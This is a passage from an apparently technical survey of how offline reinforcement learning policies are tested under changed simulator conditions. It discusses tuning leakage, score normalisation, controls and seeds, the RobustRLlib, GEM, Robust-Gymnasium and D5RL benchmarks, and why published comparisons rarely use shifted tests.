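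Testing 20 candidates for ten full 1,000-step episodes each takes 200,000 steps in the changed environment, 40 times the 5,000 transitions that ODRL gives a learner. Researchers may keep only the 20 average returns, which contain much less information than the transitions but can be enough to change which candidate they choose.

Running the chosen policy again on new episodes corrects a different error, which comes from picking the highest of several noisy measurements. If 20 policies are equally good and each measured average has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest measurement will typically be about 9 points too high. New episodes remove that bias, but the policy was still selected because it suited $P'$.

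To keep a zero-shot claim valid, a researcher should tune on nominal data or on development shifts, which are changed environments set aside for tuning and declared as such. The shifts in the final test should play no part in any choice. What the result supports then depends on how the researcher chose the policy:

| Information used to choose the policy | What a good score under the test shift supports |
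|---|---|
| Nominal recordings only | Zero-shot robustness, with no trial runs at all |
| Trial runs in the nominal simulator | Zero-shot robustness, for a developer who has that simulator |
| Trial runs on declared development shifts | Generalisation from those shifts to others |
| Trial runs on the test shift | Adaptation by policy selection, with a stated budget |

Selecting a policy on the test shift is reasonable if the paper labels it correctly. A robot's owner might well be able to try eight policies on a wet floor before choosing one, and the protocol of Jackson and colleagues would suit that case, with $P'$ as the target environment.

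Tuning on nominal data alone is the cleanest option, but it gives the developer no reason to prefer a robust policy. Fitted Q evaluation and learned models have the same limitation when they use nominal recordings, because they then estimate returns under $P$. Development shifts let the developer select for robustness. For example, a developer could use half and double gravity to choose how strongly to smooth a policy, then test the result with restricted joints. Mediratta and colleagues used separate validation levels on Procgen for the same purpose.

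A test also supports a broader claim when its shifts are further from the development shifts. After tuning at twice normal gravity, a test at 2.1 times is technically new but nearly the same condition, so a test at five times normal gravity, or with a different kind of change, would show more. The researcher should therefore publish both sets of shifts.

A test shift is also no longer unseen once someone changes the algorithm in response to its results. This is hard to avoid with a public benchmark such as ODRL, because everyone uses the same gravity and friction settings and researchers design new methods using the published results. One solution is to publish a range of settings in advance, freeze the policies, and only then draw the test values at random from that range. Anyone who revises the algorithm afterwards needs a new draw, and preferably a new kind of shift as well.

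## Scoring and reading results under changed conditions

Once the frozen policies have run in the changed environment, the researcher has to turn their returns into a verdict, and the choice of metric can decide it. Suppose policy A scores 90 in the nominal environment and 50 under a shift, while policy B scores 60 and 45:

| | Nominal score | Score under the shift | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
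| Policy A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| Policy B | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |

### Score and retention

A scores higher than B in both the nominal and the changed environment, so it is the better choice for either one or any mixture of the two. B has higher retention, which means it is less sensitive to the change. Retention is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes policies depend less on the original conditions.

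B's smaller loss could still matter to the robot's owner if conditions may become worse than those tested. If each policy kept losing points at its own rate, their scores would meet at 42 when the shift reached 1.2 times the tested size, and B would lead beyond that. But two measurements per policy are too few to show whether the decline is linear.

Retention is a ratio, so it can be misleading when a policy's nominal score is low. A policy that scores 2 under nominal conditions and 3 under changed conditions has a retention of 150%. If the same policy drops from 80 to 40 on another task, its average retention over the two tasks is 100%, although its total score has nearly halved. A negative nominal score makes the ratio meaningless.

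The share of performance a policy retains also depends on which return counts as zero. D4RL's normalised score sets zero at the random agent's return, which is about −280 on HalfCheetah. A policy whose return on that task falls from 1,000 to 500 therefore retains 50% of its raw return but 61% of its normalised score.

### Which expert counts as 100

Suppose a policy earns a return of 1,500 in the changed environment, and a random agent earns 0 in both environments. If the reference is an expert that earns 3,000 in the nominal environment, the policy scores 50. If the reference is an expert trained in the changed environment, where it earns 1,800, the policy scores 83.

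The score of 50 compares the policy with good performance under the original conditions. It is the relevant score for a factory that needs the same output whatever happens to its robot. The score of 83 compares the policy with what a learner can achieve under the new conditions, so it separates the policy's weakness from the difficulty of the task. In this example, most of the shortfall comes from the harder task, because even the retrained expert loses 40% of the nominal return.

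Calculating retention requires the same references in both environments. If the policy earned 2,700 in the nominal environment, its score there is 90 and its retention is 50/90, or 56%. Dividing 83 by 90 would compare scores on two different scales and give 93%.

Within a single test condition, changing the references can't change the order of the policies, because it rescales all of them in the same way. It can change the order of their averages over several conditions. Suppose the nominal expert earns 3,000, and experts retrained under two shifts earn 1,800 and 3,000:

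| | Return, shift 1 | Return, shift 2 | Average score, nominal expert | Average score, retrained experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 1,500 | 1,800 | 55 | 72 |
| Policy D | 900 | 2,700 | 60 | 70 |

D scores higher than C when the nominal expert is the reference, but lower when the retrained experts are, because using retrained experts gives more weight to the harder shift. ODRL uses experts from the changed environment as references, while Chen and colleagues keep the same two references for every shift in RobustRLlib. Averages from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared, even where both change gravity.

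The score also depends on how well the expert was retrained. If the expert in the first example had stopped improving at a return of 1,600, the same policy would score 94 instead of 83. A paper that uses a retrained expert should report the expert's return and training budget.

### Mean, worst case or severity curve

The mean over test conditions is a sensible summary when the robot will meet those conditions in roughly known proportions and good runs can make up for bad ones. If a single failure could destroy the robot, the worst result is more useful, though the policy may do even worse in untested conditions between or beyond the tested ones.

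Noise makes the worst of several measurements look too bad, just as it makes the best of several candidate policies look too good. Running the worst setting again with new episodes corrects this.

When the severity of the deployment conditions is unknown, researchers should publish the whole severity curve, which plots the score at each tested value. The horizontal axis should show the physical quantity, such as gravity from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal, rather than the distance from nominal. Light and heavy gravity can affect a gait quite differently, and merging them would hide the difference.

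The curve is more useful if it also marks the conditions on the real machine. Chen and colleagues did this for a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Its controller was a vision-language-action model, trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both match the second of the four severity levels in the simulated test, so a reader can see which part of the curve applies to the robot's current conditions and how much margin remains.

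The same experiment shows why equal-looking steps in severity can be misleading. The model retained 95% of its nominal performance at the largest tested change in gravity, but only 33% at the strongest image blur. That blur altered the images by only 13%, while a brightness change that altered them about seven times as much barely reduced performance. Performance was measured by how closely the robot followed the recorded movements, so these percentages are not rates of successful battery insertion.

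### Controls

A low score under a shift can mean that the policy is fragile, that the task has become impossible or that the test is broken. Five controls help to tell these apart and to separate real differences between methods from chance:

| Control | Problem that it can expose |
|---|---|
| A random policy, run in the changed environment | The setting rewards any behaviour, or the trained policies no longer do anything useful |
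| Behavioural cloning on the same recordings | The robustness comes from the recorded behaviour, with no help from the algorithm |
| A policy trained in the changed environment | The setting may be too hard for any policy |
| Several training seeds | One training run was lucky |
| Paired episodes | One policy met easier episodes than another |

Researchers often count episodes when they should count training runs. Suppose that policies from different seeds differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the episodes of any one policy differ by 20. With five seeds and 20 episodes for each, the standard error of the average is

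$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{5} + \frac{20^2}{100}} \approx 4.9$$

Treating the 100 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 2.2, which makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is. Running 1,000 episodes per policy would reduce the true standard error only to about 4.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just five training runs.

In paired episodes, every policy gets the same start states and the same random draws of the perturbation. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the returns of two policies in the same episode have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

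$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\sigma = 20$ and 20 episodes, the standard error of the difference between two particular policies is 6.3 without pairing and 3.2 with pairing, if the paired returns have a correlation of 0.75. Pairing should help most when each episode has its own motor fault, because a severe fault lowers both policies' returns. It probably helps little when gravity is the only change, since D4RL's walking robots start every episode in nearly the same pose. Pairing can't remove the differences between training seeds.

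### A test in which every method scored near zero

In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced an offline algorithm that proposes many candidate actions at each step, typically 1,024, and executes the one with the best combination of a cautious value estimate and similarity to the recorded actions. They trained the networks on D4RL data, froze them, and scaled the masses of the robots' body parts by different factors during testing. They compared the algorithm with behavioural cloning.

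On AntMaze, both methods scored close to zero across the range of masses, so the test couldn't rank them. Wang and colleagues still published the plot, but they called the test uninformative for AntMaze and did not treat the result as a failure of the algorithms.

The reward may be one cause, because the ant earns nothing until it reaches the goal. A policy that covers 90% of the route therefore scores the same as one that falls over at the start. If that is the problem, smaller changes in mass might show differences between the methods, or a second measure might, such as the share of the route the ant completes.

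The near-zero scores may instead come from a fault in the evaluation code. In the paper's main results, GEM averaged 66.28 on AntMaze with ordinary masses. The plot's horizontal axis includes the ordinary mass, and its caption describes near-zero scores across the scale. If the score was near zero at the ordinary mass too, the changed masses can't be the cause. Evaluators can check this by running the ordinary mass through the same script as the altered ones and confirming that it gives the expected score before they interpret the other results.

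The baseline has to come from that script because GEM's nominal AntMaze scores also vary within the paper. A separate table for the version with 1,024 candidates lists six scores that average about 38. On the medium maze with "diverse" data, the two tables give 82.67 and 11.76. A researcher who combined the nominal score from one setup with the shifted score from another could mistake this difference for an effect of mass.

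The paper has similar plots for the walking robots and Maze2D. Their shaded bands show variation between tasks rather than between training seeds, so they don't indicate whether GEM's results relative to cloning would hold if both methods were retrained.

### How RobustRLlib specifies its tests

RobustRLlib covers far more methods and conditions than the GEM test, but it uses only two of the five controls: several training seeds and paired episodes. Chen and colleagues compared 12 offline and eight online methods in its main test, using a common format to describe every perturbation. Two examples for Hopper show how the format works:

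| Field | Weak motor | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the change enters | Dynamics | Dynamics |
| Factor: what changes | Motor strength | Force on the torso |
| Mode: how the software constructs the change | Parametric (a fixed value) | Non-stationary (varies over time) |
| Magnitude | 0.8 times nominal | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | Same value throughout | New random direction for each push |
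| Schedule | None | 12 steps out of every 250 |
| Seed | No random draws to control | Makes the directions reproducible |

The schedule matters because "motor strength 0.8" could describe several tests. RobustRLlib also includes a motor that weakens gradually from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps, and one whose strength cycles between 0.8 and 1.2. Other modes draw random noise, search for a harmful perturbation or combine several changes. Besides dynamics, a perturbation can apply to observations, actions, rewards or costs, or delays, or it can be a "semantic" change such as a different background or a moved goal.

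Altered rewards need separate treatment because a frozen policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions, so changing them at test time would not affect its behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore corrupted or delayed the rewards during training and tested the resulting policies in the nominal environment. Their results measure tolerance of bad training signals rather than tolerance of environment shift.

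The benchmark has 273 perturbation configurations. The main test accounts for 220 of them, half online and half offline, and changes one factor at a time at four levels of severity. Another 44 come from 22 perturbations of Hopper, each run once for online methods and once for offline ones. The other nine include the combined shifts.

The 220 configurations in the main test contain only 148 different conditions, because the online and offline halves use the same 72 settings for the three walking robots. These conditions cover gravity, body proportions, motor strength, friction, wind and interference with actions, but not sensor noise.

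### Training data and scoring in RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues trained the offline methods on one dataset per task, each with about a million transitions:

| Task | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Minari's "medium" datasets |
| Adroit hand, opening a door | Expert recordings from D4RL, in Minari's version |
| Ball in an open maze | D4RL recordings, in Minari's version |
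| Lunar lander | 1,741 medium-quality episodes that Chen and colleagues recorded from SAC agents |

They trained every method with five seeds on the nominal task, except for online methods that vary the simulator during training. They then froze the policies and ran each one for 20 paired episodes per condition. They used the policy from the end of training for every method except robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which Panaganti and colleagues designed for uncertain dynamics. For RFQI, they used the best checkpoint.

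One dataset per task is too few to show whether a method's robustness depends on the quality of its training data. This is a serious limitation because switching between medium and expert data reversed the ranking in Ayabe and colleagues' motor-fault experiments.

The return that corresponds to a score of 100 also differs between tasks. For the walking robots and the door, it is D4RL's expert return. For the open maze and the lunar lander, it is the nominal return of IQL, one of the methods being compared. IQL's score under a shift is therefore its retention on those two tasks, but not on Hopper. None of the four standard offline methods is plain behavioural cloning, although TD3+BC includes a cloning term.

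### The lead of the robust methods

In the main test, the 14 methods designed for robustness scored higher on average than the six standard ones at every level of severity. Both groups' scores fell as severity increased, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

This is good evidence that the robust methods as a group did better in these tests, but weaker evidence that their robustness features were the reason. The lead is a difference in score, not in retention, so it includes any advantage the methods already had in the nominal environment. The two groups also have different proportions of online methods, six out of 14 against two out of six, so any difference between online and offline scores affects the lead.

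DR-SAC, an online method, varies the simulator during training. For the walking robots, it drew gravity, body proportions and motor strength from between 0.9 and 1.1 times their nominal values. The mildest tests used 0.9 and 1.1, the ends of that range, so DR-SAC had already trained on similar conditions. This may explain some of the larger lead at that level.

The same level can mean very different amounts of change in different tasks. On Hopper, the most severe of the four motor tests reduces strength to 0.6 or raises it to 1.4. In the offline maze, the mildest motor test reduces it to 0.4 and the most severe to 0.05. Averaging "level 1" results across tasks therefore combines a barely noticeable change with a very large one.

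### Offline and online gains

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much each type of method gained over its own base algorithm, such as IQL with and without an added robustness feature. This comparison is more informative than the overall lead because it removes the strength of the base. The table gives both figures in points, with 95% intervals for the gain over the base:

| Type of method | Gain over its base algorithm | Methods in that comparison | Lead over the standard group |
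|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline:** changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
| **Offline:** changes the training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 |
| **Offline:** generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 |
| **Online:** changes the learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 |
| **Online:** changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 |

The three offline methods that generate possible futures all build on IQL, and they beat it by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. They lead the standard group by 9.8 points, but about three quarters of that lead came from starting with a good algorithm. For the offline methods that change the training data, the one available comparison shows no gain.

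The benchmark compares only five of the eight robust offline methods with a base algorithm. The other three, including RFQI and RORL, have no matching base, so the benchmark can't show how much their robustness features add.

The average for offline methods that change the learning rule also combines widely different scores. It covers RFQI, RORL and ATLA-IQL, a version of IQL trained against an adversary that alters its observations. The published differences imply that ATLA-IQL scored about 11 points above the standard group. If the three methods count equally, RFQI and RORL together must have averaged slightly below that group. Yet Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust method, so either RFQI did very badly or RORL is strong only on some of the tests.

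The online gains were larger, but the online methods also had advantages that an offline learner can't have. Some trained in altered simulators. Two of the three that change the learning rule trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for their base algorithm, PPO. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original work on those methods used it, but some of the gain may come from the longer training.

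They suggest that offline gains are small partly because the fixed datasets cover too few of the tested conditions, and because conservative training leaves less room for improvement. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark didn't test them, since it didn't vary the datasets or how conservative the training was. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training seeds, not how much the gains might change on other tasks.

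### Methods outside their intended shifts

In the 44 tests on Hopper, the methods' stated purposes only partly predicted their results. DR-SAC, designed for changes in dynamics, was the best online method for those changes and also for delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against false observations, led on observations and also on altered actions. The best offline method varied with the source of the shift.

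These results are evidence against choosing a method by its label alone, but the labels may still be useful. Both online leaders did best on the shift they were meant to handle, as well as on others. In the main test too, methods that target dynamics scored highest under changed dynamics, both online and offline. The tests of individual shifts used only one robot, so different methods might lead on another robot.

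Chen and colleagues tested RORL and ATLA-SA-PPO under combined shifts on Hopper and on Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. The Hopper test changed friction, masses and motor strength, occasionally pushed the torso, added noise to the motors and delayed each action by one or two steps. On both robots, the combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

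Changed dynamics caused the largest loss on both robots. On Hopper, the delay caused the second-largest loss, reducing the score by about two thirds, although it lasted only 8 to 16 milliseconds. On Pusher, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter. But the size of each loss depends on the ranges the researchers chose. Pusher's link masses could be anywhere from 0.03 to 32 times their nominal values, so the large loss from changed dynamics is unsurprising. With narrower ranges, a different change might have caused the largest loss.

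RORL's result on Hopper is the clearest evidence here about offline learning. The paper's list of offline datasets doesn't include Pusher, so it's unclear what data RORL was trained on for that task.

A return or success rate can also leave out damage that matters in deployment. In a further test, Chen and colleagues compared online methods on a simulated arm that opens a drawer. Two methods each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under the tested shifts, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within the allowed budget in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

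### Comparison with Robust-Gymnasium

RobustRLlib covers more algorithms than earlier benchmarks, but fewer tasks than some of them. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 60 tasks in 11 families, including walking robots, mazes, kitchen chores, simulated hands, humanoids and tasks for several cooperating agents. Its software can disturb the observed state or reward, the action, or the environment itself, and can do so at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Not every task supports every kind of disturbance.

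| | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Building test environments | Comparing algorithms |
| Tasks | More than 60 | 14 |
| Robust algorithms evaluated | 4 | 17 |
| Evaluation of delays | No | Yes |
| Evaluation of several shifts at once | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks for several agents | 12 | None |

The entries on algorithms, delays and combined shifts follow a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who had a stake in the result, although two of them also worked on Robust-Gymnasium. Gu and colleagues name time delays as one reason observations may be wrong, so the "No" means only that they reported no evaluation of delays.

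Gu and colleagues also use a large language model as the adversary. The model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to observe. This method needs no access to the policy's networks, but the severity of the test depends on how well the language model finds harmful states. The test would therefore be hard to repeat from a description that gives the allowed size of the error but not the language model used.

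Robust-Gymnasium is set up for online learning, in which the agent receives disturbed observations and rewards and updates its policy from them. For a zero-shot offline test, a researcher would use the disturbed environment only for evaluation. Several Robust-Gymnasium task families also appear in D4RL, including the walking robots, AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and Adroit. The researcher would first need to check that the observations match the format of the recorded data and that the undisturbed version reproduces the expected nominal score.

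### A checklist for reporting results

A report on a test under changed conditions should include:

1. The nominal and shifted scores of every policy, from the same script and simulator version, with retention as an addition.
2. The returns that count as 0 and 100, and the environment in which the researcher measured them.
3. The exact values of each perturbation, how often they change within an episode and, for an attack, how it searches.
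4. Any data, practice or tuning that a method had in conditions like the test, including any development shifts.
5. Results for a random policy, behavioural cloning and a policy trained in the changed environment.
6. The number of training seeds and of paired episodes, with intervals calculated over seeds.
7. The full severity curve for each task, with offline and online methods in separate tables.
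8. A note on any setting in which every method fails, with the average calculated both with and without it.

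## Why published comparisons stay with the unchanged simulator

Many new offline algorithms are still published with scores from the unchanged simulator only. Papers from 2026 clearly document this practice but rarely explain it, so most of the reasons below are inferred from the drawbacks and benefits a shifted test would have for researchers.

### What papers from 2026 test

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) compares a new algorithm, DriftQL, with ten others on 27 D4RL tasks and 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer collection of simulated robot tasks. Every test uses the unchanged simulator. For the robustness section, the researchers replaced 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones while collecting the training data, but they kept the test environment the same, so the experiment measures tolerance of poor data. The list of appendices doesn't include a test in a changed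 environment either. The researchers were probably aware of the issue, since Danesh had also led the 2025 paper on safe domain randomization, which deals with changed dynamics.

*GoldenStart* (Zhang, Sun and Xiong, 2026) reports offline results on ten of the same OGBench tasks, D4RL's six AntMaze tasks and five tasks with camera images. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses OGBench for all its experiments. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) includes nine D4RL locomotion tasks, and *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes six.

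Some papers use words that make tests in the unchanged simulator sound broader than they are. *DRIVE* (2026) says that D4RL's datasets of varying quality test an algorithm's "generalization", but only the recorded data varies. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) call their method robust partly because it beat its competitors on five of six D4RL tasks with poor data coverage, although those tasks used the usual robots and physics.

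These examples don't show what share of the field reports only scores from the unchanged simulator. Some authors also test under changed conditions. Wang and colleagues, for example, altered the robots' masses to test GEM. When a paper reports no such test, readers can't tell whether the authors ran one and left it out.

Papers occasionally give a reason for their choice of benchmark. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies using D4RL partly on the grounds that leading methods such as CQL and IQL are also evaluated on it.

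### Copied scores

Houssaini and colleagues compare their method with ten competitors on 77 tasks. They report that they copied 725 of the 770 competitor results from earlier papers, produced 18 themselves and left 27 blank. The blanks are for three methods on the nine locomotion tasks, where they found no published scores and lacked the computing power to produce reliable ones. Most of the copied scores come from *Flow Q-Learning*, a 2025 paper by Park, Li and Levine. Zhang and colleagues took the competitors' scores in their offline comparison from the same paper.

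Authors can copy a score only if their test is the same as the original one. A published table also contains scores rather than trained policies, so anyone who wants to add a column for half gravity has to train every competitor again. Houssaini and colleagues trained DriftQL for a million steps on each OGBench task and 500,000 on each D4RL task, with eight seeds. The same training for ten competitors would take

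$$10 \times 8 \times (50 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 27 \times 500{,}000) \approx 5.1 \text{ billion steps}$$

Zhang and colleagues measured 3.1 milliseconds per training step for their method. At that speed, the training would take about 4,400 hours, or six months, on one graphics card. Simpler methods train faster and many laboratories have several cards, but copying the nominal scores takes almost no time.

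Nearly all of this computation would go into training the 6,160 policies, which could then be frozen and tested under any number of shifts. Running each policy for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 17 hours per shift at half a millisecond per action, the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured, plus the simulator's own computing time. Target-data tests, however, require new training for each shift.

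Copying published scores can also be fairer to competitors, because a method's developers have more reason to tune it well than a rival who reruns it. Houssaini and colleagues found no published D4RL locomotion scores for FQL, the algorithm from *Flow Q-Learning*, so they ran it themselves. It averaged 63, compared with a copied average of 90 for ReBRAC. They used the official code and followed the published tuning procedure, but a reader can't tell whether FQL's developers would have got a higher score.

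### Choosing the shifts

Researchers have not agreed on a set of shifts for zero-shot tests. ODRL's developers complained about researchers building their own environments, but their benchmark comes with data from the target environment, and its scores aren't comparable with RobustRLlib's.

Some authors therefore still build their own tests. *DiSA-IQL* (2025) trained policies for a soft robot to reach goals in one half of a ring-shaped region, then tested them on goals in both halves. The test is sensible for that robot, but the comparison covers only three other algorithms, perhaps because there were no published scores to copy.

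Readers may also suspect that authors chose shifts that favour their own method. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies across shifts with a standard deviation of 10 points. An author who tries 20 shifts and publishes the three most favourable will show an average lead of about 15 points. Another author might fix three shifts in advance and get the same result by luck. Readers could not tell the two tables apart, so the careful author gets little credit for the extra work.

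However, *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann et al., 2026), a study of algorithms that look for unusual data points, found that a favourable choice of benchmarks could put a competitive algorithm first but couldn't easily make a consistently weak one competitive. Similarly, in the example above, a method that was really 30 points worse would still be about 15 points behind on its three best shifts.

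A shifted test is also a risk for authors whose method already leads in the unchanged simulator. It may confirm the lead or remove it, as the easy joint change removed OTDF's lead over DROCO. Authors may have to report a large drop in score even if their method wins, as with DROCO under the easy body change.

Authors who claim their method is robust to changed conditions have a different incentive, because they need a shifted test to support the claim. If this explanation is right, shifted tests should be much more common in papers about robustness than in papers about offline learning generally. The papers on RORL and DROCO fit that pattern, but testing it properly would require counting shifted tests across a large sample of papers.

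### What came after D4RL

D4RL became less useful for comparing new methods as scores rose. The first ten methods all failed on the medium-sized AntMaze with "play" data, but ReBRAC, a method from 2023, scores 90 there in the table by Houssaini and colleagues. Over all 27 D4RL tasks, ReBRAC averages 76 and DriftQL 72, so DriftQL's developers could not have shown an overall improvement using D4RL alone. On OGBench, DriftQL averages 54, ahead of FQL, the next best method, at 44 and ReBRAC at 31.

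Some D4RL tasks are still far from solved. On the Adroit door, hammer and ball tasks, no method in the table scores above 11 when the data come from people or from policies that imitate them.

Researchers could have made the old tasks harder by changing the test conditions, but the best-known successors mainly introduced new tasks and data. In *D5RL*, Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024), including Kumar and Levine, who also worked on D4RL, described D4RL as increasingly saturated. They objected that its simulated robots are "fictional" and based theirs on the specifications of real ones, the four-legged A1 and the Franka and WidowX arms. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced eight types of environment and 85 datasets, with tasks that require stitching, long-term planning and handling randomness.

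Most of these tasks still take place in the environment that produced the data:

| Part of the benchmark | Difference between recording and test | Environment shift? |
|---|---|---|
| D5RL, A1 at a new speed | The speed that earns the reward | No |
| D5RL, A1 on a hiking course | Flat ground in the recordings, slopes and bumps in the test | Yes |
| D5RL, standard kitchen | In one task, the combination of objects to move | No |
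| D5RL, randomised kitchen | Each episode has a new arrangement, in the recordings and in the test | No |
| D5RL, sorting toys and shoes | Each episode has new objects from the same pool | No |
| OGBench, single-task version | The goal | No |

In the randomised kitchen, the kettles, microwaves, textures, lighting and camera angles vary. A policy will probably never have seen the exact arrangement it meets in a test, so the task measures generalisation. But Rafailov and colleagues don't describe keeping any objects or textures out of the recordings, so the test arrangements come from the same distribution as the training ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* explains that each environment in the single-task version of OGBench has five test goals, and that the rewards in the recordings change to match the goal.

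The hiking task is therefore the exception. The A1 receives the direction to its next waypoint and readings from its own body, but no information about the ground ahead. The table compares the hiking scores with those for the two new speeds, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best result:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | IQL | TD3+BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 0.75 m/s | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
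| Running at 1.25 m/s | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Hiking | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Behavioural cloning almost reaches the top score on the hiking course, so the change in terrain was either mild or well within what the recorded gait could handle. CQL's failure can't be attributed to the hills alone, because it also failed on flat ground. That comparison is indirect, however, because the hiking policies learned from a different dataset. Running the same hiking policies on flat ground would give the missing nominal score needed to calculate retention.

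Neither Houssaini and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on D5RL. They don't explain why in their papers, but one possible reason is that *Flow Q-Learning* had already reported OGBench scores for ten methods.

### Evidence and argument about benchmarks

Even with the simulator unchanged, the choice of tasks affects how large an improvement looks. Houssaini and colleagues tuned DriftQL on one goal in each OGBench environment and used the same settings for the other four goals. DriftQL leads FQL by 10 points over all 50 tasks, but by only 4.5 points over the ten tuning tasks, which are also the ten that Zhang and colleagues report.

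In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed on several widely used sets of benchmarks that choosing different tasks can significantly change how algorithms compare. They also argue that benchmarks may bias the direction of research, because each one reflects a view of what is important. This argument is plausible, but the changes in ranking don't prove it.

The concern is older than D4RL. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argued that reinforcement learning is particularly vulnerable to "environment overfitting", in which an agent scores well because its design suits the test environment. They proposed testing on several environments drawn from a distribution. Their related paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed problem generators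 with adjustable parameters to specify the variations a learner should be able to handle.

In Mannor and Tamar's opinion (*Towards Deployable RL*, 2023), research is full of small modifications that will probably work only on particular benchmarks, and current benchmarks ignore what a deployed system needs. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) similarly argues that popular benchmarks across AI encourage researchers to chase top scores and report results selectively.

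For offline reinforcement learning, these are hypotheses about how researchers behave. Researchers could test them by comparing the methods submitted to a conference before and after it starts requiring scores under changed test conditions. Language-model leaderboards attract far more attention, yet *The Trust Paradox* (2026) notes that there is little evidence of how researchers use even these in everyday work.

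### The case for a fixed test

A fixed test also lets readers compare methods from different papers. The DriftQL and *GoldenStart* papers don't include each other's methods in their results tables, but both report the same ten OGBench tasks. GSFlow, the method from *GoldenStart*, averages 47.1 on these tasks and DriftQL averages 43.0. GSFlow is far ahead at moving two cubes (51.3 against 23), and DriftQL is ahead in the giant maze (32 against 10.4). The papers used different numbers of seeds and some results vary widely between seeds, so the small difference in the averages means little. If each team had chosen its own gravity setting, readers could not have made even this rough comparison.

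Shared tasks can also speed up a field. *The Trust Paradox* cites ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, as an example of how a common task and scoreboard can quickly focus researchers' efforts. Fast experiments help too. Rafailov and colleagues kept each D5RL experiment under 12 hours on a single graphics card, and they argue that testing on physical robots would slow algorithm development. But this argument, like Fu and colleagues' case for simulation, doesn't require the simulator's settings to stay fixed.

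A better reason to test in the unchanged simulator is that policy-induced shift is still hard. In OGBench's large humanoid maze, no method in the table by Houssaini and colleagues averages more than 11. With the physics fixed, researchers can look for the cause of such low scores in the data and the learning method. Researchers who study only this problem and claim nothing about changed conditions have little reason to add a test under those conditions.

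### Who would pay for shifted tests

Proposals to make shifted tests more common differ mainly in who would have to do the work:

| Proposal | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences require a shifted column | Authors, especially in small laboratories | Authors may run fewer seeds to save computing time |
| A benchmark's maintainers test policies under hidden shifts | The maintainers | Repeated submissions reveal information about the shifts |
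| One team reruns all the methods | That team and its funders | One team's tuning affects every method's score |
| Authors publish their trained policies | Each author, but the cost is small | It doesn't settle which shifts to test |

If the new column were required, anyone proposing a method would have to do the six months of computing in the earlier example. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the scale of experiments in the field already often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. Researchers with a fixed computing budget might make room for the column by training fewer seeds. Going from eight seeds to two would double the uncertainty that comes from differences between training runs.

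Conferences could limit the burden by requiring only a few shifts. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) studies how to choose a small set of datasets that ranks methods in nearly the same order as a large one. Researchers could choose shifts in the same way, but someone would first have to run many methods under a large set of shifts.

Hidden shifts would prevent authors from tuning their methods to the test settings, but the maintainers would have to run every submission, keep the settings secret and limit the number of submissions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and finds that letting developers test several versions privately and submit only the best one tends to favour large companies. A robot leaderboard could have the same problem unless it allowed one submission per method and published every result.

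Settings may leak anyway, so the maintainers should know how many leaks it would take to change the winner. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It mainly concerns language models, but the maintainers of a robot benchmark could do the same calculation for shifts in test conditions. They could also publish a problem generator of the kind Whiteson and colleagues proposed and keep only the test draws secret. Authors would then know which kinds of change to prepare for, but not the exact values.

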